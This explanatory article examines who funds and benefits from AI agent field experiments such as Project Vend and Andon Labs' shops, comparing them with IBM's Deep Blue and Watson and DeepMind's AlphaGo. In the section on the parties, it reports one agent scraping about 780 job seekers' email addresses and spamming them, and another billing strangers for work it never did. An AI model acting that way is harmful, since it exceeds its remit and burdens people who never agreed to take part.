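# Commercial and reputational incentives behind AI agent field experiments

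## What an agent field experiment is and who has a stake in it

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, a memory and a goal, and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. In an agent field experiment, the organisers have an agent work with real people, real money or live websites, and then publish what happened. Since 2025, companies, charities and universities have put agents in charge of shops and a café, had them raise money for charity, and told them to start businesses from nothing.

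Many of the organisers stand to gain from the result, or from the attention that any result brings. In an experiment where an AI model runs a shop, for example, the company that supplies the model also sells it, and the startup that set up the trial may sell tests to that company. The findings may still be sound, but to judge them, a reader has to ask who paid for the experiment, who supplied the model and who wrote the account.

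The main cases are these:

- Project Vend is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which a Claude agent has run since 2025 in what Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls a "free-form experiment" with the startup Andon Labs.
- In the AI Village, AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, has since April 2025 given a group of agents their own computers, a shared chat and usually a new goal each week.
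- Andon Market is a San Francisco shop, open since April 2026, where an agent named Luna manages human staff on Andon Labs' behalf.
- Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described another Andon Labs venture, a Stockholm café whose staff take instructions from an agent over the messaging service Slack.
- CRUX is a series of trials led from Princeton University, the first of which had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review.
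- For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a startup gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible.
- Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, has models think up their own businesses and compete for profit.

### How an agent works

The model inside an agent only takes in text and images and puts out text. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and software around the model, lets it act as, for example, a shopkeeper. Binksmith describes one scaffold in *How the AI Village works*. The software sends the model a prompt containing standing information about its situation and tools, the notes it has saved so far, and the most recent events. The model replies by choosing a tool, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or sending a message. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot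 and sends a new prompt, and the loop starts again. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the software prompts it about every 40 actions to write down what it needs to keep, then opens a new session with those notes.

Any result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, so people can disagree about which to credit or blame. Anthropic attributed many of the Project Vend agent's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and better business tools, and concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. That explanation may be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells the model, and a single run cannot test it. The AI Village staff roughly checked the effect of their own scaffold by running a second copy of one model in a different scaffold for four months, and Binksmith reports that they noticed no major difference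 in competence.

### Field experiments, benchmarks and pilots

The term "field experiment" comes from economics. In *Field experiments*, Harrison and List (2004) proposed six factors that determine the degree to which an experiment is a field experiment: who the subjects are, what information they bring, what goods change hands, the task or trading rules, the stakes, and the environment. By these criteria, Project Vend was partly a field experiment. The goods and money were real, but the customers were Anthropic employees, whom the company called not entirely typical. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send real email.

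Economists also expect a field experiment to isolate the effect of a treatment, which most agent trials don't do. List (2026) is concerned with such designs in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, and notes that companies such as Amazon, Netflix and Uber now run thousands of field experiments to test products and prices on real customers. An agent trial usually has one agent, one shop and no comparison group, so it can show that something happened but provides little evidence of how often it would happen again or what caused it. List's subjects are people, who in a "natural" field experiment go about their day unaware of any study. In an agent trial, the organisers study the agent, and the people around it serve as its environment, whether or not anyone has told them so.

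A benchmark is a standard test, usually scored automatically, that anyone can apply to many models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, simulates the kind of business that Project Vend ran for real. Each model manages an imaginary vending machine for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, the paper that introduced CRUX, that such tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates results. But a capable agent may also fail because it ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

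Their alternative, the "open-world evaluation", is close to what "field experiment" means here. It typically involves a live setting, long and complicated work, very few tasks, human help with incidental obstacles, and a close reading of the agent's logs in place of a single score. This realism leaves few runs to compare, and results may differ more between two attempts by the same agent than between two different agents, so Kapoor and colleagues think these trials cannot cleanly rank models. When people have stepped in to help, it is also hard to tell how much the agent did.

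A product pilot may look just like a field experiment to an outsider. In a pilot, a company tries a product on a few customers to decide whether to sell it more widely, and it has no particular reason to share what it learned. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose and documentation. When Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, the setting was real, but the main aim was to ship repairs. Kapoor and colleagues count such work as an evaluation only if someone has systematically and publicly documented what the agent did.

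An agent field experiment can also be a commercial operation. blooloop's *Andon Market* presents the San Francisco shop as both a retail outlet and a live experiment. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench ran on Pion, Andon Labs' own platform for autonomous companies. The trial therefore tested the platform as well as the models.

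### The parties

"Developer" here means a company that builds and sells the model under test, and "evaluator" means any other organisation that tests it. Several other groups have smaller or less visible stakes.

| Party | What they put in | What they can take out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Models, money, sometimes premises and staff | Data on long-running behaviour, sales, a good name |
| Evaluation startups | Labour, scaffolds, cash for the agents to spend | Contracts, investment, recruits |
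| Nonprofits | Donors' money, labour, an audience | Grants, readers, data to share |
| Universities and public institutes | Expertise and researchers' time | Publications, policy influence, model access |
| Investors | Capital | A more valuable stake in the startup |
| Host organisations | Floor space, employees as customers | A novelty for staff, an early look at the technology |
| Journalists | Attention | Stories |
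| Workers | Labour under an agent's instructions | Wages |
| Strangers | Time, attention, occasionally money | A product or service, or nothing |

Money matters because the work can be expensive. Costs in the survey by Kapoor and colleagues ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and Binksmith puts the AI Village at around $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure. Model access, meaning whatever a developer lets an evaluator use, is harder to replace than money, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model or waive terms of service that some kinds of safety probing might breach. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to grant both the access and the waivers, which suggests how much independent evaluators depend on developers' goodwill.

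One organisation can also appear in several rows of the table. In Project Vend, Anthropic supplied the model, the premises and the customers, and published the account. Andon Labs evaluates models, and its main customers are AI labs, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. Y Combinator backed the company in 2024 and so has an interest in its growth, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, which gives the company's slogan as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The experiment also helps with hiring, since applicants are told in a job advert on the Y Combinator site that the vending machine in Anthropic's office "was a huge hit". By August 2025, the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but these hosts are not a random sample of workplaces.

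Academics and journalists can also have ties to the experiments. The Princeton-led paper has co-authors from Microsoft Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute and AI Digest, whose AI Village is one of the ten cases the paper surveys. Staff of *The Wall Street Journal* took part in Project Vend's second phase by trying to trick the agent.

The people who deal with the agents have the least say in the experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the two full-time staff whom Luna hired, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Strangers have no such contract. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, one agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam, and another billed strangers for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices, but by then the recipients had become unpaid participants in the experiment. To prevent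 this, the AI Village now requires staff to approve any first contact with a real person, and they may do so only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient.

### Conflicts of interest

Medicine has debated sponsorship for much longer than AI has, and its terms apply well to AI. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. In research, the primary interest is the integrity of the work. Secondary interests include money, but also professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. The report's chapter "Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest" adds that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences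 anyone. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't imply misconduct.

Agent experiments involve commercial incentives, such as model sales, testing contracts or investment, and reputational ones, such as seeming capable, careful or interesting. Medical policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the committee said explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than reputation. Similar rules for agent experiments would miss a good deal, because even a charity with no product to sell needs donors and readers to find its work striking.

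The two incentives can also favor different results. A developer would presumably like its agent to look competent, while an evaluator that specializes in safety has some reason to welcome a worrying result. Not every sponsor, then, has an interest in making the agent look better than it is.

The Institute of Medicine committee also held that a conflict is more serious when the person has more discretion, and organisers of agent trials have a great deal. They choose the task, decide when to step in, and pick which episodes to recount from weeks or months of logs. The CRUX team counted five interventions in its app trial and held the agent responsible for only one. It classed a crash of the scaffold software as an infrastructure fault and acknowledged that this was a judgment call. Such openness is unusual; Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked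 at least one basic element, such as a record of human interventions or public logs.

### Motive, influence and deception

An agent field experiment can be both useful research and good publicity. Anthropic said it ran Project Vend because models are of limited economic use until they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and more data on this would help people understand what models can do. Both economists and prospective customers would want that data. Publishing the results lets outsiders examine the work and also gets the company's name into the newspapers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, a report for the San Francisco news site SFist, calls Andon Market a stunt and concedes that covering it helps Andon Labs, but also says it could be an early sign of how ordinary businesses will soon operate.

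Critics of these experiments tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that a sponsor had a motive. Documents can show that a sponsor had an interest by recording who paid, who holds shares, who buys from whom, and what a company tells recruits. They do not show what anyone was thinking, which outsiders usually cannot establish, according to the National Academies chapter.

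A critic needs a comparison to show that the motive changed the work. An independent team might repeat the task, or someone might compare the published episodes with the full logs. The second check is possible for the AI Village because its staff have released more than a year of transcripts, and AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who will study them. A contract or an early draft could also reveal a sponsor's influence.

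Medicine also has enough studies to compare company-sponsored drug trials with other trials. Articles on the sponsored trials reach conclusions that favour the company's product more often, a pattern known as the funding effect. Even so, the Institute of Medicine acknowledged another possible explanation, that companies pay for trials they already expect to succeed. Agent experiments are too few and too different from one another for a similar comparison. A sponsor may also influence which questions get studied without changing any results, and comparing logs with reports would not reveal that.

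The last claim, that an experiment misled the public, requires evidence that readers came to believe something false and that the belief came from what the organisers published or left out. This claim can be true without the other two, since a team with no sponsor can mislead people by presenting one lucky run as typical. A sponsor can also shape a study without misleading anyone if it is open about its role.

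Barmann's article shows how easily the claims are confused. It describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing, which is a claim about motive. It then suggests that the organisers led Luna to dismiss a worker, because they had reminded the agent of its own staff handbook shortly beforehand. That raises a fair question about the organisers' influence on the agent, but nothing in the article ties the reminder to a wish for publicity. Barmann took much of the story from Andon Labs' own blog post, so a critic alleging deception would have to find something that the company left out.

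## Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo: what earlier demonstrations earned their sponsors

It is too early to know what agent field experiments will earn the companies behind them, but three earlier public demonstrations of AI by technology companies are old enough to judge. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2011, another IBM system, Watson, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In each case, the company that built the machine also helped stage the contest.

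### IBM as host and contestant

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996, at the invitation of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that was celebrating its fiftieth anniversary. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, announced on an online forum that IBM had accepted the invitation (Hsu, 1995, *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*). Kasparov won by four points to two, but IBM reportedly valued the free advertising at more than $250 million (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*).

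IBM organised the 1997 rematch in New York itself. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), IBM put up $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser, while ACM officiated. The playing rules look ordinary. In the copy posted online in *A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), each player gets two hours for the first 40 moves, and Kasparov may choose the clock.

But IBM also controlled the building, the press room and all access to the machine, and its control over access affected the chess. Top players prepare by studying each other's games. IBM's team had Kasparov's whole career to study, and it hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on the machine. Kasparov had almost nothing to study, because IBM had rebuilt Deep Blue in secret since the Philadelphia match.

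Soon after losing, Kasparov complained in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". "Arbitrator" was unfair to ACM, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had a point, since IBM was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They did not doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov himself admitted that he had accepted the conditions.

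The match lasted six games. Kasparov won the first, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, resigning after 19 moves. Up to 500 people at a time watched on screens in an auditorium, most of them paying $25 a game, and more than 300 journalists received accreditation. Estimates of the online audience are much less reliable. Business Standard (1997) reported a million hits a day on the match website, whereas Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, reported 22 million in the final hour of play alone. A "hit" is a request for a file, and one visitor can generate dozens, so neither number measures how many people were watching.

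### The logs

Kasparov's suspicions began with the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's best players could have found. He resigned, and learned the next day that he could have forced a draw. He could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move had overlooked the draw, and he hinted that a human had helped it. He asked for the logs, the printed record of the machine's calculations before each move.

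Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on computer game-playing, thought there was an obvious technical explanation. Deep Blue chose moves by searching possible continuations to a certain depth and scoring the resulting positions. On this move, its first choice looked worse the deeper it searched, so it searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three and chose the bishop move. The search was deep enough to find all the move's advantages but slightly too shallow to find the draw.

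IBM refused to hand over the logs during the match. Hoekenga reports that Benjamin defended the refusal by saying that nobody expects a human player to reveal his analysis to his opponent halfway through a contest. That is a good reason, but it no longer applied once the match was over. On the day of the last game, the team's leader, C. J. Tan, promised to publish the logs in journals (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). Hoekenga writes that Kasparov got his printouts the following day, but in an article published in *Time* about two weeks after the match, Kasparov said he still lacked the complete set. Both accounts can be right if IBM gave him only some of the printouts.

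IBM eventually put logs on its website, and in 2002 three of Deep Blue's builders described the machine in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. No evidence of cheating has come out, but the company that stood to gain from the result also held the only records that could confirm it, and released them when it chose.

### The refused rematch

Kasparov wanted a rematch on new terms, with ten games over 20 days, an independent organiser, and advance access to the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games. Tan said IBM would consider a third match. His colleague Joe Hoane was less enthusiastic. Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* quotes him as telling reporters that "there are a lot of great chess players". In September 1997, IBM announced that Deep Blue had retired. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," Keene quotes a spokesperson as saying. Kasparov compared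 the company to an investor who takes his profits and runs. Keene, a grandmaster, had predicted the retirement and bet on it.

IBM retired Deep Blue without settling how strong it was. Six games are a small sample, and Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also noted that IBM had paid for its place opposite the champion, while a human challenger would have had to beat other grandmasters first. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, called the match a show and offered to bet $10,000 that Deep Blue would lose to a grandmaster outside the top 50, but IBM never arranged such a match.

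Kasparov later turned down a match too, according to Hsu. After leaving IBM, Hsu bought the rights to the chess chip and wrote to Kasparov's agent in late 1999. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) relays Hsu's open letter, in which the agent's final answer is that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way". The letter gives only Hsu's side of the email exchange, and he had neither a machine ready nor a sponsor. Still, it counts against the simple story that Kasparov was eager for a rematch and only IBM was afraid of one.

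IBM may have declined a rematch to protect its win, or simply to move its researchers on to other work. It had a reason to protect the win, since a second victory would have been smaller news than the first and a defeat would have undone it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu says that in the years that followed, the matter was "a done deal" and the press had lost interest, which made a new match less likely. By then, other matches had also shown that computers could compete with the best players. Hsu could point out that Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, had both failed to beat programs running on ordinary PCs. IBM's contest could not be repeated and its sample was tiny, but the conclusion most people drew from it turned out to be correct.

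### What IBM earned

An executive at IBM's public relations agency was unusually frank about the company's motive. She said in PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* that IBM staged the match mainly for the attention it expected to get. She was speaking for the agency, not for the managers who approved the project, and Hsu's own interest in the problem went back to his student days.

Deep Blue brought IBM enormous publicity, though nobody knows what it was worth. IBM estimated $500 million, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's report, while Keene cites experts who said $200 million. Such figures usually represent what the same space and airtime would have cost as advertising, and don't measure any effect on computer sales.

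The claim that the match lifted IBM's share price calls for more caution. In its favour, Schaeffer and Plaat report that the shares rose by more than $4 after the second game and by more than $10 over the match. The Irish Times' *IBM savours Deep Blue win* reports that they gained $3 after the final victory to reach a record $170.50. IBM then had roughly 490 million shares, so a $3 rise added about $1.5 billion to its market value. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* likewise says that investors gained billions through the good publicity.

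IBM's shares had other reasons to rise around the time of the Deep Blue match. Four days before the first game, the company announced a 14% dividend increase and a plan to buy back up to $3.5 billion of its stock. The *Los Angeles Times*' "IBM Boosts Dividend, Plans Buyback" (1997) reported that the shares jumped $8 that day, amid a market-wide rally. That one-day rise was nearly as big as the one people attribute to the entire match.

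Economists separate such influences with an event study. They estimate from earlier months how a share normally moves with the market, use this to predict its return on the day in question, and subtract the prediction from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average return when the market is flat. If the remainder is large compared with the share's ordinary daily noise, the news may have caused it. The press accounts give raw prices without this adjustment. A $3 gain on a $167.50 share is 1.8%, and a big technology company's shares can move that much on a day with no news. It is plausible that the chess match raised the price slightly, but we can't establish that from these figures.

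Evidence of extra sales is weaker still. EBSCO says that supercomputer sales boomed. Deep Blue was a specially programmed version of the RS/6000 SP, a machine IBM sold to businesses. In September 1997 the company launched a model that was 58% faster, which the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd* describes as an improved chess-playing supercomputer. But in his letter to shareholders in IBM's *1997 Annual Report*, the chairman wrote that the company had to do a better job of "strengthening and positioning" its servers, and he named the RS/6000 as one of two lines that needed particular attention. He listed Deep Blue first among the year's technical breakthroughs, but he reported a 38% rise in the share price over the year without crediting chess for any of it.

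IBM certainly gained a lasting symbol. Its *1999 Annual Report* placed Deep Blue among its products "for the ages", and the company still tells the machine's story. On its corporate history page, *Deep Blue*, IBM says the design has been widely used in financial modelling, data mining and drug development, but names no customer or drug.

Hsu says IBM was careful during the match not to call Deep Blue artificial intelligence, because the machine did one computation very well and nothing else. Much of the exaggeration about Deep Blue came from the press, including *Newsweek*, whose cover read "The Brain's Last Stand". Reporters could have consulted better-informed people, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said, according to MIT News, that nobody knew how to make a machine understand a simple children's story. IBM has since become less cautious, and now says on its history page that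 the win heralded a future in which supercomputers and AI "could simulate human thinking".

### Watson: from quiz show to hospital

The same page names Watson among Deep Blue's successors. IBM tried to turn Watson directly from a showcase into a business. Watson answered questions posed in ordinary English by searching a large stored library for candidate answers and scoring each one by many methods. It pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the best candidate was high enough.

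IBM had less control over this contest because *Jeopardy!* belonged to someone else. The journalist Stephen Baker followed the negotiations for his book *Final Jeopardy* (2011). IBM worried that the show's writers would compose clues to trip up a machine, so the producers used clues already written for ordinary contestants and left out any with pictures or sound. The producers made IBM build a device that physically pressed the buzzer. They recorded the games on a set at IBM's research centre. Watson received each clue as text and got an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, which let it time its buzzes more consistently than its opponents could. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most celebrated champions. IBM gave the $1 million prize to charity.

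The contest aired over three evenings, from 14 to 16 February 2011, according to the Miami Herald's *History of IBM*. It consisted of only two games. IBM's researchers had a better measure from 55 practice games against strong former contestants, of which Watson had won about 70%, though few viewers will have seen that result. They also described the system at length in research journals. All this was sound evidence that a computer could play *Jeopardy!* extremely well.

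IBM wanted Watson's *Jeopardy!* win to show that the system could do more than play a quiz show. Within the year it had signed up a health insurer, and cancer centres followed. It set up its Watson Health division in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data. Rometty (2016) redefined IBM as a "cognitive solutions and cloud platform company" in *A Letter from the Chairman*, her letter to investors for 2015.

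Medicine was a different sort of problem from a quiz, where each clue has one agreed answer that someone has usually written down. A patient's records are incomplete and full of abbreviations, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to learn whether the choice was right. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, and that the company had trained the system on a small number of invented cases. The results were better at Manipal Hospitals in India, where doctors found that Watson's advice matched their own panel's in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreeing with doctors is a modest achievement for an expensive product, and it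 doesn't show that any patient did better.

In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed sum. The sale is an imperfect test of the quiz system because "Watson" was by then a brand name for many products, some of which had little to do with the machine on television. The University of Texas auditors who examined the MD Anderson project looked at contracts and spending and expressly gave no opinion on the technology. Even so, the television win was a poor predictor of how useful Watson would be in hospitals. It gave IBM access to hospital executives years before the company had a product that could justify their attention.

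### AlphaGo: a showcase with papers attached

Six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, DeepMind explained in *Nature* how the program worked. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a neural network trained on 30 million positions from human games to suggest promising moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The program used the first network to choose which continuations to explore and the second to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

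DeepMind then put up $1 million for a five-game match against Lee in Seoul in March 2016. It agreed the rules and time limits with him in advance, and AlphaGo won 4–1. By DeepMind's count, more than 200 million people watched. The moves of all five games are public, including the fourth, in which AlphaGo played badly after Lee made a move it had rated extremely unlikely.

Like IBM, DeepMind chose its opponents and decided when to stop. It retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, after a 3–0 win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. But by then AlphaGo had also won 60 straight online games against leading professionals. When DeepMind retired the program, it released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. That October, a second *Nature* paper presented a version that had learned without any human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

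DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code, so outsiders could not rerun the match with Lee, but they could build their own version from the papers. Researchers at Facebook did so, released their program for anyone to use, and reported that it beat top professionals 20–0. After that, nobody had to trust DeepMind on the main point. The *Nature* papers also brought prestige, and the first did not reduce interest in the match, so the science and the publicity hardly competed. Unlike the publicity, the papers gave other people a way to check whether DeepMind was wrong.

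DeepMind had no Go product to sell, so its gains from AlphaGo are hard to put a dollar figure on. Google did find a commercial use for the match. Two months later, it unveiled the custom AI chips that it would later rent to cloud customers, and mentioned that AlphaGo had run on them against Lee. The South Korean government responded to the match within days by announcing about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research, which suggests that a showcase can influence public policy as well as customers. Within the field of AI, AlphaGo's method mattered more than the match. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told a sister publication that machine learning had driven most of the progress since 1997, and the article includes AlphaGo among its examples.

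### Games and shops

Some of this applies to agents running shops, including the questions of whether the sponsor holds the only records, whether anyone else can repeat the trial, and how closely the task on display resembles the work the product is sold to do. Agent experiments may compare well with Watson on the last question, because customers can often already buy the model that runs the shop, and stocking shelves is closer to ordinary office work than a quiz is to oncology.

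In other ways the comparison makes the new experiments look better than they are. Chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go all had rules and a way of keeping score before any AI company took an interest, so neither IBM nor DeepMind could turn a lost game into a won one. Running a shop has no fixed point at which the agent has won or lost, and if the agent goes broke, the organisers can call the experiment a useful lesson, perhaps correctly. Kasparov also had good reason to look for flaws in Deep Blue and the skill to find them, whereas a customer who gets a cheap drink from a confused agent has little reason to investigate.

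The human players had also agreed to take part. Kasparov knew he was playing Deep Blue, and he received the $400,000 loser's prize. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, however, spammed job seekers who had not agreed to take part.

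## Project Vend: how a developer and its partner shared the work and the report

Anthropic wrote both of the main reports on Project Vend, which were about its own model in its own offices. Andon Labs built the hardware and software, restocked the shelves, and played the wholesaler in the first phase. The project had no outside official, unlike the 1997 chess match, which IBM paid for but an outside society officiated.

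The idea for Project Vend came from Andon Labs, according to its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. They had already made unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities for Anthropic. In February 2025 they released the first Vending-Bench, a simulation, and then wanted to try the same thing with a real machine. They expected vandals to wreck it in a public place, so they asked their contacts at Anthropic, who thought it sounded fun and gave them space. The first version took about three days to build because they reused the simulation's code and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. If the founders are right, Anthropic accepted an offer from a small supplier that was already working for it, rather than commissioning the shop as an advertisement.

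### Who paid whom

Little is public about the financial arrangement between Andon Labs and Anthropic. Petersson says that Andon Labs built tests, put them on a server and let Anthropic use them for free until people there decided they should probably pay. Backlund calls Anthropic an early customer. Neither founder gives a price or says whether Project Vend was part of the paid work.

According to the excerpt Anthropic published from the agent's instructions, Andon Labs charges by the hour for physical work, such as restocking or inspecting the machine, but answers questions for free. The hourly rate and the agent's opening balance are left as blanks for the software to fill in. Even with those numbers, a reader could not tell whether the fee was real money passing between the two companies or only a rule of the experiment.

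Anthropic describes Andon Labs as a partner and thanks it in both reports. It does not disclose whether it paid a fee for the project, who paid for the stock, or who absorbed the early losses and kept any later profits. It also doesn't disclose the publication terms, so outsiders don't know whether Andon Labs could have published its own account first, or whether Anthropic could have cut material from it. Andon Labs' founders now talk freely about the shop's failures, which makes a strict gag clause unlikely. But if they hope to keep Anthropic as a customer, they may be tactful even without a contractual obligation.

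### Phase one: a month at a loss

The first report covers about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had to choose the stock, set prices, reorder in time and deal with customers over Slack, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius did some of this adequately. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. Anthropic's staff also began asking for dangerous items as soon as they could talk to it, and it turned down those requests.

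Claudius was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. The shop's value fell most sharply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

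Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but it opened the same report by remarking on how close the agent had come to success. Futurism, a technology news site, took the same facts as showing how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Futurism is hardly neutral either, since it gains readers from mockery. Still, a reader who saw only the list of events would probably not have concluded that the agent came close to success.

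### Phase two: more agents, more tools, three cities

Anthropic published its second report in December 2025. By then it and Andon Labs had changed almost everything about the shop.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a merchandise designer |
| Tools | Web search, notes, Slack, an imitation email system | Also a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders and a view of what each item had cost |
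| Quoting a price | On the spot | After required research into price and delivery time |
| Location | San Francisco | San Francisco (with a second machine), New York and London |
| Customers | Eager to win discounts | Growing tired of asking for them |

The CEO agent, named Seymour Cash, was meant to make Claudius focus more on profit. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After it was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently.

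But the CEO granted such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. Quoted alone, the 80% figure would therefore make the CEO look far more effective than it was. Anthropic reports these changes as proportions, not in dollars, so outsiders cannot work out whether the shop became less generous overall. Anthropic thought the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO. The two agents ran on the same model and shared the same weaknesses, and they sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

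Anthropic gives more credit to the dull parts of the redesign. The most useful changes included a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This raised prices and made deliveries slower, but the quotes were realistic. The merchandise agent, Clothius, also did well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of the shop's overall weekly profits, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. A second chart gives margins by product. Branded stress balls, the most popular custom item, had a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them lost 50%. The Decoder reported that the shop was now profitable.

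### What "profitable" leaves out

Anthropic was more guarded than The Decoder. It wrote that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and joked that a cynic might question the foreign expansion of a business that could not yet reliably profit from its most popular items. It did not publish accounts. For an ordinary shop, the sum would be roughly:

profit = sales − cost of goods − labour − computing − space and equipment

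Anthropic labels its chart "profits" without listing which of these costs it subtracted. The omission matters because the business was so small. In one message that Anthropic quotes, Seymour Cash congratulates Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, about double the target, and forbids any price with a margin under 50%. At exactly that margin, the day's sales would have left about $204 after paying for the goods. At $20 an hour, a wage assumed here for illustration, that would pay for about ten hours of human work, and a day that only met its target would pay for about five. The same message also shows why an agent's own sums can't replace accounts. It gives sales so far of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 but understates the remaining gap by about $64.

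Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to deliver and stack goods and to resolve problems with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the San Francisco shop, and Anthropic thanks two other people for doing the same in their own offices. The agents also couldn't pay suppliers themselves, because Anthropic wanted a human to check each purchase. That was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the human stopped a bad purchase. If that happened regularly, some of the profit was due to the human checks.

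Other costs are equally hard to assign. The tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them in-house. Whether the cubes were profitable overall depends on who paid for the machine and how they spread its cost. The shop was in Anthropic's offices. Computing also costs money even when agents produce nothing with it, as Backlund noticed when he woke to find that they had sent each other emojis all night.

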